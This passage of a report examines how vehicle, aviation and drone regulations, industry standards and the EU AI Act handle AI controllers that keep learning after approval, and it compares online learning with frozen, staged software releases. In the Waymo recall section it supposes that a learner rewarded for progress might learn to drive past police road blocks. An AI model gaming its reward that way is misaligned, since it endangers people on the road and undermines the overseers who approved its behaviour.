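
Both texts require a manufacturer to have an audited safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the system's life. The manufacturer must submit a safety case with evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads. Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use* notes that none of these methods is enough alone. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human, according to Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*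 (2026). After approval, the manufacturer must monitor performance and report serious events, and each vehicle must record safety-relevant data.

These requirements suit a changing system better than a single pass-or-fail test would because they extend beyond the day of approval. But NHTSA's list of the draft's main provisions has no item on learning in use, and the discussions before the vote were mostly against allowing it. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, took the position "Self-learning functions in operation not allowed" (Krid, 2021). A year later, the carmakers' association OICA agreed with the FIA on online learning and supported requiring approval for new versions of AI software that is relevant to type approval (GlobalAutoRegs, *Views on Artificial Intelligence*, 2022).

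Industry practice was similar. An expert from the International Telecommunication Union praised CLEPA and OICA's *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023) for describing a sequence of developing, testing, freezing and deploying software. Draft UN guidance from the same year, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, recommended that AI updates not significantly change certified functions without renewed certification. None of these statements is a binding ban on learning in use, but a manufacturer would probably have to persuade the authority that the system's learning was part of the approved design and not a series of changes to it. This is easier for a steering gain with fixed limits than for a learned control policy.

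Regulation No. 156 also creates a practical obstacle, because the manufacturer has to assess whether each update affects an approved function and, if it does, go back to the approval authority. A company can do this for a release every two months, but not when a million cars each change overnight.

The Netherlands proposed a different approach in October 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, authorities would audit how a company manages its data, model development, change control and monitoring, instead of approving each model update again. This would help companies that retrain offline and release often. It could also cover online learning, but only if "change control" can mean controlling the rule that makes the changes. In the same month, Japan asked for work on driving systems that consist of a single AI model, because their decisions are hard to reproduce and investigate. Online learning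 makes investigation even harder, since the model that caused a crash may have changed before anyone examines it.

The rules on user override are also unsettled. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council argued in October that readers could think the text requires the system to begin a handover whenever the user asks. Under their proposals, a system that relies on a user as its fallback would begin a handover only if the user seemed available to drive. It would reduce its control gradually as the user took over, and could increase it again if the vehicle responded unsafely. If the user wasn't ready in time, the system would stop the handover and bring the car to a safe condition, or keep driving if the user had started the handover.

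Gradual transfer of control is sensible for safety, but the person and the system would both be steering for some seconds. A log that recorded only the moment of deactivation would miss this period. A recommendation on data recording, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists time-stamped activation, deactivation and fallback events, and detailed data around collisions. A system that learns in use would need that detailed data recorded during every override. The UK has also pointed out that the new rules don't require a record of a remote shutdown, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

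The European Commission wants to add explicit steps that lead from in-service findings to corrective action and a review of the approval. These steps would be essential for a learning system, but adding them may take a while. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the final drafts of the next amendments are due by January 2029.

The framework AFP described does not cover assisted driving, so it excludes Tesla's supervised FSD and openpilot. A separate UN regulation on driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, leaves responsibility with the driver and forbids the system from impairing the driver's control. An assistance system that gradually learned to resist the driver's steering would presumably break that rule, though the change might not be noticeable on any single trip.

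### Industry standards

Developers can use two voluntary standards to build a safety case. UL 4600 covers autonomous products. It sets out what the case has to address, including changes after deployment, but does not prescribe particular tests. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It builds on ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which deals with hazards that arise even when every part works as designed.

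Bias in a learning controller falls mainly under ISO 21448, which covers hazards that can arise when no component has failed. For example, a lane-keeping system may adapt to a driver's push on the wheel as if the car itself had changed, and a developer who looked only for faults would miss this error. The standards help developers find such hazards and organise the evidence, but developers still have to choose and defend a limit on how far the controller may change.

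### Aviation and drones

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has made two proposals on AI, neither of them binding. It published the first, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. According to Bailey's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation*, this proposal covers data-driven AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and EASA planned a second one in 2026 to apply the framework to each area of aviation.

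In a paper for a September conference, EASA (2026) says its framework includes performance monitoring and configuration control (tracking exactly which version is in service). EASA also expects a workable human role, with training, alerts, override and recovery, and warns that putting a person in the loop is not enough by itself. It asks how authorities will detect declining performance after deployment, but the paper doesn't give a way to approve a model that changes itself in flight.

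EASA published the second proposal, Issue 03 of its Concept Paper, in June 2026. According to EASA (2026), the new issue adds reinforcement learning and covers operations where the human is remote or absent. Adding reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily permit learning in flight, because a developer can train a policy that way in a simulator, freeze it and submit it for approval. The previous issue covered only models frozen at approval, and EASA didn't mention any change to that in its announcement.

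EASA's development process shows why freezing the model matters so much. Christensen and colleagues describe the process as W-shaped because it adds stages for training and verifying a model to the usual software stages. They also note that no finite set of tests can prove a model correct for every possible input. Learning in flight would repeat the training stage but skip the verification that is supposed to follow.

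The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance separates *learned* AI, which developers train and then freeze, from *learning* AI, which continues to change in operation. A developer can assess a learned system before release, but a learning system needs assurance for as long as it flies. A drone policy trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen is a learned system, while the drone that retrained itself every few seconds in Zurich was a learning system.

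*Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scoring system for certifying software with little effect on safety, with version control and possible recertification after significant updates. Even for such software, it too excludes systems that learn in operation, because of the added complexity. Its test case, a fixed model that identifies vehicles from the air, lost points because it had no organised process for updates after certification.

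The rules on drone pilots are older and don't depend on AI. Under Part 107, the FAA's rules for small drones, the remote pilot must be able to direct the aircraft so that it complies with the rules. In the EU's open category, for low-risk flights, the pilot must be able to keep control of the drone except when the link is lost. EU law defines an autonomous operation as one in which the pilot can't intervene, and excludes such operations from the open category. Operators must seek permission for them under the rules for higher-risk flights.

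These rules protect the pilot's access to the controls but do not require the drone to respond consistently. A drone could comply even if its response to the sticks changed from week to week, which might lead its pilot to overcorrect in an emergency.

### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act contains provisions that seem written for online learning. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to let human overseers override the output and stop the system safely. Article 15 requires providers of such systems that keep learning after sale to reduce the risk that biased outputs distort later inputs. For example, a car that avoids the roads where drivers take over collects no data there that could correct its behavior.

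Article 43 normally requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. But if a system continues to learn, changes that the provider defined at the first assessment and documented don't count as substantial modifications. For example, a provider could declare in advance that a steering gain may move between 1.4 and 2.6, with evidence that the whole range is safe. A declaration that a driving policy will "improve with experience" would be too vague to assess.

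But most of the Act doesn't apply directly to type-approved vehicles and aircraft. Instead, it amends the laws on these products so that the European Commission must take certain requirements into account when it writes new technical rules. EASA cites Article 108, which does this for aviation, and describes NPA 2025-07 as a response to those requirements. They include the duties on oversight and feedback loops in Articles 14 and 15, which can therefore apply to cars and aircraft through later rules. The allowance for planned changes is in Article 43, in a different part of the Act, so it isn't automatically included. The Commission could still write a similar allowance, which would probably be the most useful single change for adaptive controllers.

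The EU approves fully automated cars under its own type-approval rules. The text on EUR-Lex requires manufacturers to document that the system is free of unreasonable risk throughout its lifetime. If the system learns in use, the manufacturer would need evidence for every version the system might become in that time.

### The release cycle

Offline retraining avoids most of these difficulties because each version stays fixed while people test it. After retraining the model on fleet logs and testing it in simulation, the developer can install the new version in cars without giving it control. The new version receives the same sensor data as the version that is driving and calculates its own commands, which the developer compares with what the car did.

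This trial is safe and uses real traffic, but it can't show the results of the new version's choices. If the new version would have braked two seconds earlier, the rest of the recording doesn't match the situation that braking would have created. The trial is best at finding sudden, unexplained differences, such as hard braking on an empty road.

The next step is a staged release. Suppose 100 cars receive the new version and each drives 200 miles a day. If hard braking normally happens once every 1,000 miles, the developer expects 20 cases a day and will notice almost immediately if the new version doubles that. But if injury crashes happen once every million miles, the group will average one every 50 days. The developer will almost certainly expand the release before it has any useful evidence on crashes, so it has to rely on indirect measures such as hard braking.

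If the new version is worse, the developer can restore the old one. This doesn't help with a fault that the old version shares, as was probably the case in Waymo's November 2026 recall. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the company recalled its cars because of problems with closed freeway lanes and with junctions where a person directs traffic. One car had tried to get past a rolling road block, in which police cars weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back.

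California had already banned Waymo from its freeways that month, and the company stopped freeway driving nationwide two days before the recall. It then fixed the fault with a software update, so the cars could stay in service on other roads. Restricting where the cars drove reduced the danger at once, without anyone having to know how to fix the software. A safety case for a learning system should also include the option to restrict where it operates, because returning to the approved policy doesn't help if that policy contains the fault.

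Online learning might not have solved Waymo's problem sooner. The cars had no driver whose takeover could show them what to do at a road block. A learner rewarded for progress and penalised for collisions might even have learned to drive past the police, if it got through a few times without hitting anything. But Hogan describes closed lanes and construction zones as a recurring issue for Waymo, so careful releases had not solved the problem quickly either.

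### Faster adaptation or fixed versions

Delaying an update lets known faults continue. If a fault appears three times a day across a fleet and the next release is eight weeks away, it will appear 168 more times before then. A version that doesn't change also becomes outdated, because roadworks, vehicles and driving habits change after its approval. Like a navigation map, it may no longer be acceptable even if it was accurate when the authority checked it.

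A vehicle often can't wait for a software release after a physical change such as propeller damage, and adaptation helped in tests of both the Zurich quadrotor and NASA's F/A-18. A fixed controller has to work with every load, tyre and battery it might be used with, so it usually performs worse than it could with most of them.

The strongest argument for fixed versions is that they leave time to find out what a takeover meant. A car that learns overnight has only its own few examples to judge by. Fixed versions also give investigators an unchanged system to examine, and every car gets each improvement or correction. The drawback is that every car also gets any mistake, whereas cars that learn separately won't all fail in the same place.

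The two arguments largely concern different parts of the software. A steering gain or a hover throttle has a true value that the vehicle can measure, and engineers can set limits on it before approval. Whether the driver was right to swerve is a judgement that the car can't make by measuring its own motion. Letting the vehicle adapt measurable values in use, but changing how it makes driving decisions only through reviewed releases, would keep much of the benefit of fast adaptation.

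Owners' preferences, which Tesla plans to learn, are harder to classify. A preferred parking space is harmless if the car still checks that it is free. A preferred lane is mostly harmless too, as long as the fixed driving model can override it. But if the car also learned that its owner likes to follow other cars closely, acting on that preference would reduce the safety margin.
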